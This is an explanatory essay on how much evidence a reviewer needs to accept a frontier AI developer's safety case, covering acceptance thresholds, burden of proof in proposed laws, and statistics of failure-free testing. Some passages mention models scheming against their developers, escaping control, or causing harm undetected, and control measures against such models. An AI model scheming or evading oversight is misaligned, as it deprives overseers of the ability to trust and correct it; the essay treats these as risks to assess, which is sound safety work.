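# How much verification evidence justifies accepting an AI developer's safety case

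## What a reviewer of an AI safety case has to decide

A safety case is a document that argues from evidence, step by step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer writes it, usually before a large decision such as whether to release the system to the public. A reviewer, who can be any person or body that did not write the case, judges whether to accept it, and someone with authority over the release makes the decision. Sometimes one body does both, as when a regulator reviews the case and grants the licence. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors, railways and aircraft for decades, but AI companies have done so only since 2024, for their most capable models. A full case can contain more claims, tests and assumptions than any reviewer can check, so every reviewer has to decide how much checking is enough.

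### The parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Most engineers would call the "objective" the main claim.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a chat model on its website and worries about chemical weapons. Its main claim might be that nobody using the website will get help that brings a novice materially closer to making a nerve agent. The developer argues that a filter stops nearly all conversations about nerve agents, and that whatever gets past the filter is too patchy to be useful. If both are true, the claim holds. The developer's evidence is the filter's results on 10,000 test requests and a report by twenty chemists who spent two weeks trying to extract a recipe and failed. The case covers only this version of the model, on this website, with the filter running. It does not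 cover theft of the model, because a thief could delete the filter.

Developers most easily leave out the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to a published template for cyber risk that links the evidence directly to the claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, without explaining why that evidence should suffice. In the chemistry example, the twenty chemists' failure supports the claim only if they tried as hard as a determined poisoner would and used the same tricks. A reviewer can challenge that assumption once the developer has written it down.

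Buhl and colleagues add the rule that a system counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. A reviewer should therefore reject a case that gives no good reason to believe it, even if they find no mistake in it.

### Where the practice comes from

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, as Feakins and colleagues recount, and other industries followed. Before then, according to Buhl and colleagues, showing that a plant was safe had mostly meant showing that it obeyed design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, because a company could obey every rule without thinking comprehensively about whether its plant was safe. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators must now approve a safety case before licensing a facility or operator, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires one for all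 the equipment it buys. The idea reached AI in 2024, through the paper by Buhl and colleagues and another by Joshua Clymer and colleagues. That year, the UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since added them to their safety frameworks, the company policies that state which dangerous abilities to test for and which precautions follow.

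Feakins and colleagues, who come from the field that used safety cases before AI developers did, point out that engineers there develop a safety case from the first design until the system is scrapped, whereas AI safety cases mostly begin with a finished model and argue from tests of it. They observe that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only one part of the argument. The criticism seems fair, and it matters to reviewers because a developer who starts arguing at release gives them little besides test results.

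Even in the older industries, Buhl and colleagues concede, there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics have complained for years that safety cases give false assurance. Practitioners use the term "paper safety" for a document that exists to confirm what its writers had already decided. Whether a safety case is more than that depends a good deal on who reads it and what they do with it.

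### How sure to be, and when to stop looking

To decide whether there is enough evidence, a reviewer needs a standard of acceptance and a stopping rule. The standard of acceptance sets how sure the reviewer must be before accepting the case. It is the highest chance of being unsafe at which the reviewer will still accept the case, where "chance of being unsafe" means the reviewer's probability that the main claim is false. The stopping rule sets when the reviewer should stop gathering evidence and decide.

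A reviewer can know how sure she must be to accept a safety case and still not know whether to stop gathering evidence. Suppose she will accept the chat model from the earlier example only if the chance that it is unsafe is at most 2%. After reading the case, she puts that chance at 5%, so she would refuse if she had to decide today.

Suppose, however, that she can hire a second team of chemists who would break an unsafe model four times in five and never break a safe one. Out of 1,000 cases like this one, 50 involve an unsafe model. The chemists would break 40 of those, leaving 10 unsafe models among the 960 that pass. A pass would therefore lower the chance that the model is unsafe to about 1%, and she could accept the case. The model has a 96% chance of passing. Unless the team is ruinously expensive, she should hire it before deciding.

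Now suppose the only chemists she can get would break an unsafe model one time in five. They would catch 10 of the 50 unsafe models, leaving 40 among the 990 that pass, or about 4%. That is above her 2% standard, so she would refuse whether the model passed or failed. She therefore has no reason to pay for the test and should refuse now. In the earlier case the advice was to go on, even though her standard and her 5% starting point were the same.

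The reviewer may still have reason to test further after the standard is met. If she starts at 1%, comfortably within the standard, and the strong team is available and costs almost nothing, there is still a 0.8% chance that the team will break the model. She would presumably want to know about that failure before the public does.

A stopping rule such as "stop after three weeks" determines when the reviewer must write her conclusion, but not what she should conclude. Similarly, anyone who asks only for "more testing" or "a thorough review" is asking for a longer search without specifying what it would have to find to justify accepting the safety case.

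### Two kinds of probability

The chance that a system is unsafe expresses the reviewer's uncertainty, so it depends on what she knows. It is easy to confuse with the failure rate, a property of the system that measures how often it fails per use, per task or per hour.

The chance that a safety claim is false depends on what the developer claimed, as well as on how often the system fails. Say the filter on the chat model lets through one forbidden request in 1,000, and the developer has measured this over millions of requests, so nobody doubts the figure. The chance that the developer's claim is false is close to zero if it claimed a rate below one in 500 and close to 100% if it claimed a rate below one in 5,000, even though the filter's failure rate is the same in both cases.

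This confusion matters most when the claim contains a very small number. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least one in ten million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose a developer claims to be below that limit, and the reviewer is 97% confident in the claim but thinks that if it is false, the true figure could be as bad as one in 1,000 per year. Her probability of such an event is then about 0.03 × 0.001 per year, or three in 100,000. That is 300 times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from her 3% doubt about the case. Reviewers can seldom be sure of an argument to one part in ten million, and a tiny figure in the claim should not lead anyone to think they are.

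### Checking the case or investigating the risk

In verification, the reviewer starts from what the developer wrote and checks for herself whether the claims are true and the evidence is sound. For the chat model, she might rerun a sample of the 10,000 test requests, read the chemists' transcripts, and confirm that the filter they faced is the one the developer will ship.

In a fresh investigation, the reviewer sets the case aside and asks how the model could contribute to a catastrophe. She might find that the model is very good at breaking into computers, a risk the developer never raised. Even careful verification could confirm every claim in the developer's case about nerve agents and miss this, because it covers only the risks the developer chose to address. But a fresh investigation takes more work, has no clear stopping point, and may leave the developer's actual argument unexamined.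 A reviewer with limited time will mostly verify, and she should say so, because readers tend to take "the reviewer accepted the case" to mean "the reviewer looked for danger and found none".

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, does both. It publishes reviews of developers' own risk assessments, which is verification. It also measures for itself how well models work without human help. In 2026 it carried out two wider risk assessment exercises, one in February and March and the other between August and October. For future exercises, it proposes its own questions about the AI agents developers use internally, including whether those agents could do serious harm undetected.

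### Who reviews, and what acceptance does

In late 2026 the people who review AI safety cases differ less in method than in what happens when they say no.

Academic groups, such as Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, usually work from published documents. When they accept or reject a safety case, they are giving an opinion, and readers decide how much weight to give it.

METR's verdict is also a published opinion, but a better informed one, because developers often let its staff see more than the public does. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it does accept access and free use of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It therefore depends on their goodwill, and the terms of that access affect how much weight its findings deserve. Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have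 official standing and sometimes classified knowledge. They too test models by agreement with the developer, and their conclusions are advisory.

Internal reviewers are the least independent and the closest to the decision. Buhl and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which one team in the company writes the case, a separate team evaluates it, and the leadership then decides. The evaluating team can stop a release before anyone outside the company has heard of it, but only if the leadership follows its advice.

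Commercial auditors are about to join them. In September 2026, leading American developers signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the plan as self-regulatory. Deadlines followed in December, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by 31 December, and to aim for a compliance review by an independent board committee by the end of January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

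In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, roughly those that could harm society at large. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, although the code does not require a structured argument. The developer can release the model without the office's approval, but a bad report can still have consequences after release, because the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

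No federal statute in the United States makes an AI model's release depend on a review. The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary scheme instead. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains that developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, and that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The 30-day limit is a stopping rule of a sort, but outsiders could not easily tell whether any standard of acceptance goes with it. Officials finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News reported on it on 10 September in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

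Congress may change this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so AI would be regulated roughly as nuclear power is. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues also remark that MONITOR would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, a government reviewer's refusal already carries more weight in practice than the text of the order gives it.

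The reviewer works in much the same order whatever effect her verdict will have. She sets the standard for acceptance before she weighs the evidence, so that she isn't tempted to adjust it to fit. She then judges how strongly the tests and the argument support the developer's safety claim, giving less weight to anything the developer or the model itself could have influenced. After that, she can decide whether another check is worth doing, taking into account harms that are rare and very large, and reach a verdict.

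## Setting the standard of acceptance from the cost of each mistake

A reviewer can mistakenly accept the case for an unsafe model, or refuse the case for a safe one and deprive people of something useful. The worse the first mistake is compared with the second, the surer she should be before accepting. Few people would dispute this for a building inspector, but scientists have been more reluctant to apply it to their own work, because it makes deciding how much evidence is enough partly a moral judgement. Philosophers argued in the 1950s about whether scientists can avoid such judgements, and their argument applies almost directly to safety reviews.

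### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Everyone in that debate agreed that values influence science in some way, since somebody has to choose which problems to study, and scientists have prejudices like anyone else. The usual answer was that such choices come before the research or contaminate it, and form no part of the method itself. Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), granted that answer some force and offered a stronger argument:

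1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever verifies a hypothesis completely.
3. So anyone who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements in their work as scientists.

The argument depends mainly on its fourth step. Suppose one factory tests a drug for a poisonous ingredient and another tests a batch of belt buckles for defects. We should want much more confidence that the drug contains no lethal dose than that the buckles are sound, and statistics alone can't explain why. There is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels of statistical significance, according to a textbook of the time that Rudner quotes. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required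 for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), thought the reasoning valid but rejected the first premise. A laboratory might test a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and find no live virus. A doctor wants to use the batch on a child, and a vet wants to use it on a pet monkey. Given the same evidence, the vet might reasonably go ahead while the doctor holds back. If the laboratory accepts the hypothesis that the batch is clean, it misleads the doctor, and if it rejects the hypothesis, it obstructs the vet. Always using the strictest standard doesn't solve the problem, because that standard is too strict for the monkey. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report a probability and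 leave each user to decide.

A reviewer who must give a verdict still has to weigh how serious a mistake would be. The vaccine hypothesis does not mention what the vaccine is for, but a safety case does state a use. Its scope names the model, the setting and the precautions, so the reviewer can judge how serious a mistake would be there. Jeffrey allowed that a scientist could take on the job of deciding separately for each use, and a reviewer has taken on that job. His example also explains why her verdict does not carry over to other uses. A developer who connects a model approved for a website to laboratory equipment increases the harm a mistake could do, as would someone who gave children a vaccine accepted only for monkeys.

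A reviewer whose opinion is only advisory could do exactly what Jeffrey recommends and publish a probability, such as 0.5%, without a verdict. Readers with different stakes could then apply that figure to their own decisions, and arguably every reviewer should publish her probability beside her verdict. But whoever decides on the release needs a threshold to compare the figure with. If nobody has stated one, that person will use one anyway, probably without noticing.

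Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept them. He argued that stating that a hypothesis has probability p means accepting the hypothesis that its probability is p. Jeffrey denied that scientists accept hypotheses of that kind either, though he considered this one of the strongest objections to his view. Rudner seems to be right, at least about reviewers. A reviewer who writes "0.5%" has decided that she has read enough transcripts to write it, and she would presumably have read more if the model could do more damage.

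### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that releasing a model is worth B and that an unsafe model, once released, causes a loss of L. Write p for the chance of being unsafe. If the reviewer accepts, the release brings in B for certain and loses L with probability p, so its expected value is B − pL. If she refuses, she gains nothing and loses nothing. Accepting is therefore better when B − pL is above zero, which is the same as

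p < B/L.

The standard of acceptance is B divided by L.

In an invented case, called the example release, a developer wants to offer a new general-purpose model to the public. The release is worth $100 million in total to everyone who gains from it, even if the model is unsafe, because an unsafe model still does useful work until something goes wrong. If the model is unsafe, releasing it also causes $10 billion of harm. Refusing the release is worth zero.

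| | The model is safe | The model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | gain $100 million | lose $9.9 billion (gain $100 million, lose $10 billion) |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

The standard is the $100 million benefit divided by the $10 billion loss, or 1%. After reading the developer's case, the reviewer puts the chance that the model is unsafe at 0.5%. Her expected loss from accepting is then $50 million, which leaves a net gain of $50 million on average. At 1%, the expected loss would equal the benefit. At 2%, accepting would produce a net loss of $100 million on average, even though the model would be 98% likely to be safe.

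Only the ratios between the dollar figures matter because, as Jeffrey notes of tables like this one, multiplying every entry by the same positive number changes nothing. So she only has to judge that releasing an unsafe model would do about a hundred times as much harm as the release does good. That is still a hard judgement, and the standard depends on it. If L were $50 billion, the standard would be 0.2%, and she would refuse on the same evidence. Two reviewers can agree about every test result and still reach opposite verdicts. If both publish their B and L, readers can find out why.

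The assumption that an unsafe model brings the full benefit affects the standard much less. If it brought no benefit, the standard would be B/(B + L), or 0.99%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The most doubtful entry in the table is probably the zero for refusing. A refused developer usually comes back with a better model or a better case, so a refusal often only delays the release. Suppose the developer could find and fix any problem in three months, and the delay would reduce the benefit by $20 million. The reviewer should then accept today only if the expected loss, pL, is below $20 million, so p must be below 0.2%. She would send the case back at 0.5%, even though that meets the 1% standard, because the 1% standard is right only if refusing means losing the whole release.

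The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing $10 billion as being as bad as a certain loss of $100 million, but people do not always see money that way. In Jeffrey's example, a man of moderate means thinks a proposition is four times as likely to be true as false. He should be glad to stake $1 on it at even odds, but not $1,000. A society that feels the same about catastrophes should set a stricter standard than B/L. A single figure for L is also misleading because some kinds of harm have no stable average and the people who would suffer the loss are often not those who would benefit.

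Many statisticians, Jeffrey reports, thought that in many problems nobody can justify a particular value for p. For such cases, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example release, the worst outcome of accepting is a loss of $9.9 billion and the worst outcome of refusing is zero, so a reviewer following the rule would refuse, even if the chance of being unsafe were one in a billion. Jeffrey calls this extreme pessimism, because it suits a game against an intelligent opponent who picks the probabilities to hurt the player, and probabilities in nature are not chosen that way. He granted that some situations must call for the greatest caution, but he knew of no account of which ones. Reviewers of AI models do sometimes face intelligent opponents, such as attackers looking for the weakest point in a filter, so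 minimax is slightly easier to justify here than in a vaccine factory, but a reviewer who always followed it would never accept anything.

### Fixed limits on risk

Safety regulators often set a limit on the risk itself instead. The best-known limit comes from aviation, where a failure that could bring down an airliner must have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour.

Guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator explains where that number comes from. Serious accidents used to happen about once in every million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. New designs had to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred possible systems failures that could destroy it, and gave each an equal share of that allowance. AI developers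 have no comparable accident record from which to derive a limit.

The aviation limit is a failure rate, so a reviewer who adopts it still has to decide how sure she must be that the system meets it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give 95% as an example, but by Rudner's argument the right figure depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive will not normally allow an activity above a certain level of risk, however useful it is. Below that level, the operator must still make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. English courts have read the duty this way since a 1949 coal-mining case.

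In the example release, the British duty could require a safety measure that the B/L standard would not. Suppose the developer could add a filter that cuts the chance of the model being unsafe from 0.5% to 0.25%, reducing expected loss by $25 million. The model meets the 1% standard without the filter, so a reviewer who looked only at that standard would not ask for it. An ordinary cost-benefit test would require the filter at any cost up to $25 million. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, the British rule would require it at any cost up to $75 million. The law sets no single multiple, but the operator has the burden of showing that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

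A fixed limit also prevents a developer from loosening the standard by claiming a larger benefit. Under B/L, a developer who persuades the reviewer that its model is worth $1 billion instead of $100 million raises the acceptable chance that the model is unsafe from 1% to 10%. A fixed limit also protects people who would bear the risk without sharing the benefit. Regulators can apply a fixed limit to a whole industry, whereas B/L applies to one release at a time. If reviewers accept fifty unrelated releases, each with just under a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 39%. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even minor risks may become intolerable when AI systems replicate them on a vast scale.

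A fixed limit takes no account of what people gain by accepting the risk, so it is the same for a model that speeds up cancer research and a model that writes limericks. Engineering alone can't determine the limit either. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, what counts as tolerable is a social and political question, and the answers vary a good deal. People seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in trains or aircraft, and by one judgement they are a hundred times less tolerant of deaths caused by self-driving cars than of deaths caused by human drivers. Reviewers can at least use B/L to produce a figure for a new technology before the public has settled on a limit, and the calculation shows the reasons for the figure. To combine the two methods, a government could set a ceiling that no benefit can raise, and reviewers could use B/L beneath it while insisting on every reasonably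 cheap precaution.

### Who has to prove what

A threshold is of little use until someone decides whether the developer or the regulator must show which side of it the model is on. Suppose a model has passed a few weak tests, and a fair-minded reviewer puts the chance of it being unsafe at 5%. If the developer must show that the chance is below 1%, the model stays off the market. If the regulator must show that the model is more likely unsafe than safe, roughly the standard civil courts use for most disputes, the model is released. The same evidence leads to opposite decisions, as it would for any probability between 1% and 50%.

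In the example release, releasing the model with a 5% chance that it is unsafe would lose $400 million on average. A threshold of 50% would make sense only if L were twice B, meaning an unsafe model would do $200 million of harm instead of $10 billion.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* treats a system as unsafe until its developer has argued otherwise, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress, published by Politico in October 2026, would put that burden on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only by petitioning a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.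 It would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

The example release would exceed the damage threshold by a factor of ten if its $10 billion of harm came from one of those three causes. It would be harder to show that the risk is "imminent". A 5% chance that a model will at some point cause a disaster is a very good reason to refuse a safety case, but a court could easily find that the risk is not imminent.

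Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public (B). Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market (L). If he is right, the court must weigh B but would consider L only as something the government has to prove.

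*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who wrote that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" to prevent abuse of the power to halt models. Cimino agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and compared the procedure with emergency orders against dangerous workplaces. He explained that the damage threshold came from Californian law and said it was probably time to reconsider it. Mowshowitz replied that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with an advanced AI model might be impossible to undo. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

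Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that another bill, a bipartisan proposal of July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". Cimino's worry about abuse is serious because an official could say that of almost any powerful model.

The harm from each mistake suggests a compromise between the two bills. Blocking a model for two weeks loses a small part of B, so by the arithmetic of delay a small chance of danger justifies it. Blocking it permanently loses all of B and should need stronger evidence. It also matters who holds that evidence. The developer has the model, the records and the staff who built it. Mowshowitz observes that under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably see inside the company only through an evaluator the company had picked. With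 so little information, a regulator who bears the burden of proof will usually lose, whether or not the model is safe.

### Whether developers can meet a strict standard

Placing the burden on developers assumes that some of them could meet it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that they probably could not for AI that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. He was considering "high-assurance" safety cases, which might have to show that a company's lifetime chance of causing an existential catastrophe is below 0.25%. If companies built AI this capable within four years, he gave them less than a 20% chance of making a case that strong.

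He arrived at 0.25% by weighing one mistake against the other, since delay also leads to deaths. About 0.7% of the population dies each year, and advanced AI might save some of those people. He stressed that 0.25% was a guess and had some sympathy for 1%.

Greenblatt doubted that compancould reach this standard, mostly for practical reasons. The developer would have to protect the model from theft by the most capable governments, which he thought no company would manage in the time available. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. He thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence on scheming would be very favourable, and even then he would put the probability of scheming at about 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would require further evidence roughly thirteen times as probable if the system were safe as if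 it were not. One source might be "control", meaning precautions that would keep a scheming model from doing harm, but he thought there was about a 40% chance that even a tenfold improvement from control would be infeasible.

These are one researcher's estimates, and he conceded that other experts might be two to four times as optimistic about scheming. Using their estimates would narrow the gap but not close it, and the argument about theft would still hold.

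He also did not expect a company to stop if it failed to make the case, because a pause might last many years and the company would lose its place among the leaders. He therefore thought research that could produce clear evidence of danger was more valuable than safety cases that nobody would act on.

This does not mean that companies should stop, and Greenblatt did not think a notably responsible one should. Such a company could use its own powerful models, even with imperfect assurance of their safety, to reduce the danger from everyone else's. A safety case for 5% risk would be easier to make than one for 0.25%, although he suspected it would still require near-perfect security. If the realistic alternative to a careful developer with a 5% risk is a careless one with a 20% risk, refusing the careful developer increases the risk.

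The threshold formula can account for this if the value of refusal is not assumed to be zero. If refusing causes an expected loss of R, accepting is better when B − pL is greater than −R, so the standard becomes (B + R)/L. Suppose refusing the example release would send its users to a rival whose model has a 3% chance of causing the same $10 billion loss. R is then $300 million, and the standard rises from 1% to 4%.

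The reviewer should be wary of this argument because any developer can claim that a rival is worse, and a company's leaders tend to think better of their own caution than outsiders do. The argument also works only if the developer's release would replace the rival's. If the rival will release its model anyway, to the same users and with the same risk, its $300 million of expected loss occurs whether the reviewer accepts or refuses. That loss then drops out of the comparison, and the standard returns to 1%. A government with authority over both companies has even less reason to relax the standard, because it can refuse the rival too.

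## How much testing supports a claim that failures are rare

A developer who has to prove that a model is safe will usually start with test results, and the best possible result is no failures. Suppose the filter on the chat model stopped all 10,000 of the developer's test requests. It might still let through one forbidden request in 5,000, because a filter with that failure rate has about a 14% chance of stopping 10,000 in a row. The reviewer needs to know which failure rates she can rule out after a given number of tests without a failure.

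### The rule of three

Write p for the failure rate per test, and suppose the tests are independent of one another. The chance that one test is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n tests in a row are clean is (1 − p)^n. When p is small, that is very nearly e^(−pn). The highest failure rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean run is therefore the one for which

e^(−pn) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives pn = 3.0, or p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For the filter, the limit is 3 in 10,000. A developer who claims a failure rate below one in a million needs about three million tests without a failure.

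If one of n tests fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p rises to about 4.7/n, because the chance of at most one failure is e^(−pn) × (1 + pn), which falls to 5% when pn is 4.74. Further failures raise the limit in the same way.

| Failures in n tests | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Tests needed to claim "below one in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
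| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7.8 million |

These figures hold only if the developer fixes the number of tests in advance.

The "95%" means that a model that failed more often than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of doing this well on the test. It doesn't mean that the reviewer should be 95% sure of the claim, because how sure she should be also depends on what she believed beforehand. Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that the two interpretations require numbers of tests that differ by exactly one if she started with no opinion and thought every failure rate from zero to one equally likely.

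### One failure in a billion hours

Supporting the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Two 1993 papers explained why engineers could not avoid this testing requirement for software.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a flight-control system that may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so a tester watching one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. The wait would be 114,000 years with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with ten thousand. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

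Butler and Finelli also considered a method in which programmers fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment on six programs, the failure rate had fallen along a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale as programmers removed faults. Butler and Finelli extended those lines to the failure rate that aviation requires. Finding just the last fault that must be fixed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

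According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. They would have to watch a billion hours without a failure before giving the system an even chance of another billion. The same arithmetic applies to conversations. If a model has passed three million tests and is then used on a website that handles three million conversations a day, it has about an even chance of failing on its first day.

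A short test can support a stronger claim only if the observer starts with more confidence in the system. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of someone who will test a system for only 1,000 hours but wants to claim an even chance that it will run for a million hours without failure. That person essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

Such a belief could come from the developer's record. If the developer's last n models were all safe, and the reviewer knows nothing else, she should put the chance that the next is safe at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight safe models in a row would give the ninth a 90% chance of being safe, but the remaining 10% is ten times the standard in the example release. This estimate also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, which is doubtful when the developer is releasing it because it can do things the last one could not.

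Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), when computing had become much cheaper. They accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but pointed out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether it recognises a failure. AI developers are in a similar position. They can run three million short conversations by using many copies of a model side by side, but nobody will read them all, so a program has to judge them. If that program notices only half of the failures, three million clean results provide only as much evidence as 1.5 million perfectly judged ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

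### Working from a few stated beliefs

Since so much depends on the reviewer's beliefs before the test, she needs a way to state them honestly. She may be 90% sure that a system is sound, but hardly anyone can say how the remaining 10% divides among the possible failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, she states only the beliefs she can defend. The statistician then considers every complete set of beliefs consistent with them and uses the one that gives the developer the least favourable result.

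Suppose the developer's main claim in the example release is that the model gives seriously dangerous help in fewer than one conversation in a million. Before seeing any tests, the reviewer is 90% sure that the model never gives such help, and she will say nothing about the other 10%. The least favourable assumption is that the other 10% sits just above one in a million, since a model that failed more often would be easier to catch. After three million clean conversations, a perfect model is certain to have passed, and the borderline model had a 5% chance of passing. The chance that the model is unsafe is now at most

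(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05) = 0.55%,

which meets the 1% standard. About 2.4 million clean conversations would have been enough.

Being 90% sure that a system never fails is a strong belief. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini called this the "probability of perfection" and argued that good engineering practice is evidence for it rather than for any particular failure rate. It is reasonable to believe this of a short program that shuts down a reactor, but hard to believe it of a large language model. If the reviewer is instead 90% sure that the model fails less than once in ten million conversations, the answer rises only to 0.74%.

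But suppose she will say only that she is 90% sure the failure rate is below one in a million. The least favourable assumption is then that good models fall just under that limit and bad ones just over it. Both would pass the test equally often, so her 10% doubt would remain however many clean conversations she saw. Under this method, she can learn from the test only if she has some reason from outside it to think that a good model's failure rate would be far below one in a million.

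### Testing again after a failure

Littlewood and Wright's paper grew out of the assessment of software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Testing had to show, with 99% confidence, that the software would fail in at most one in 1,000 emergencies, which required 4,603 simulated emergencies without a failure. If the software failed partway through, its programmers would have to fix the fault. Littlewood and Wright asked how much more testing the regulator should then require.

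One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This gives the developer no credit for the emergencies the software handled before it failed, but it also ignores the failure, which may be a sign of careless work or a needlessly complicated design. As Littlewood and Wright pointed out, any system will eventually pass if its owner can repeat the test often enough, even if nobody fixes anything. Software that fails on average once in 1,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing each time, so it has a 63% chance of passing at least once in a hundred attempts.

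They proposed counting all the demands and failures seen so far. A regulator who starts with no opinion about the failure rate needs 4,602 demands in total if none fails, 6,635 if one fails and 8,402 if two fail. If the software fails on demand 1,000, it must handle another 5,635 without failing, more than the original test required. If it then fails again after 2,000 more, it must handle a further 5,402. A failure on the last demand of the first test would require only 2,033 more, because the successful demands before it still count.

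The rule assumes that a repair does not make matters worse, and Littlewood and Wright said they had not accounted for repairs that introduce new faults. This is a serious gap for AI models. A programmer who corrects one line of reactor software can often see what else that line affects, whereas retraining a model to remove one bad behaviour can change its answers on any input. A cautious reviewer might count each failure but give no credit for the successful demands before it, as if it had come on the first demand. In the reactor case, that would mean 6,634 further demands.

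### Stopping when the results look good

Developers and reviewers rarely fix the number of tests in advance. They watch the results come in and may be tempted to stop when the figures look good. Suppose a model fails exactly once in a million conversations on average, so the claim "below one in a million" is narrowly false. The model has a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. Its chance of passing increases if the developer can keep testing after a failure until the upper limit drops below one in a million, following the table above. The chance rises to 7.6% if the developer may continue to 4.7 million tests after one failure, and to nearly 11% if the developer may continue to 7.8 million after three. If the developer may continue indefinitely, the model is certain to pass eventually.

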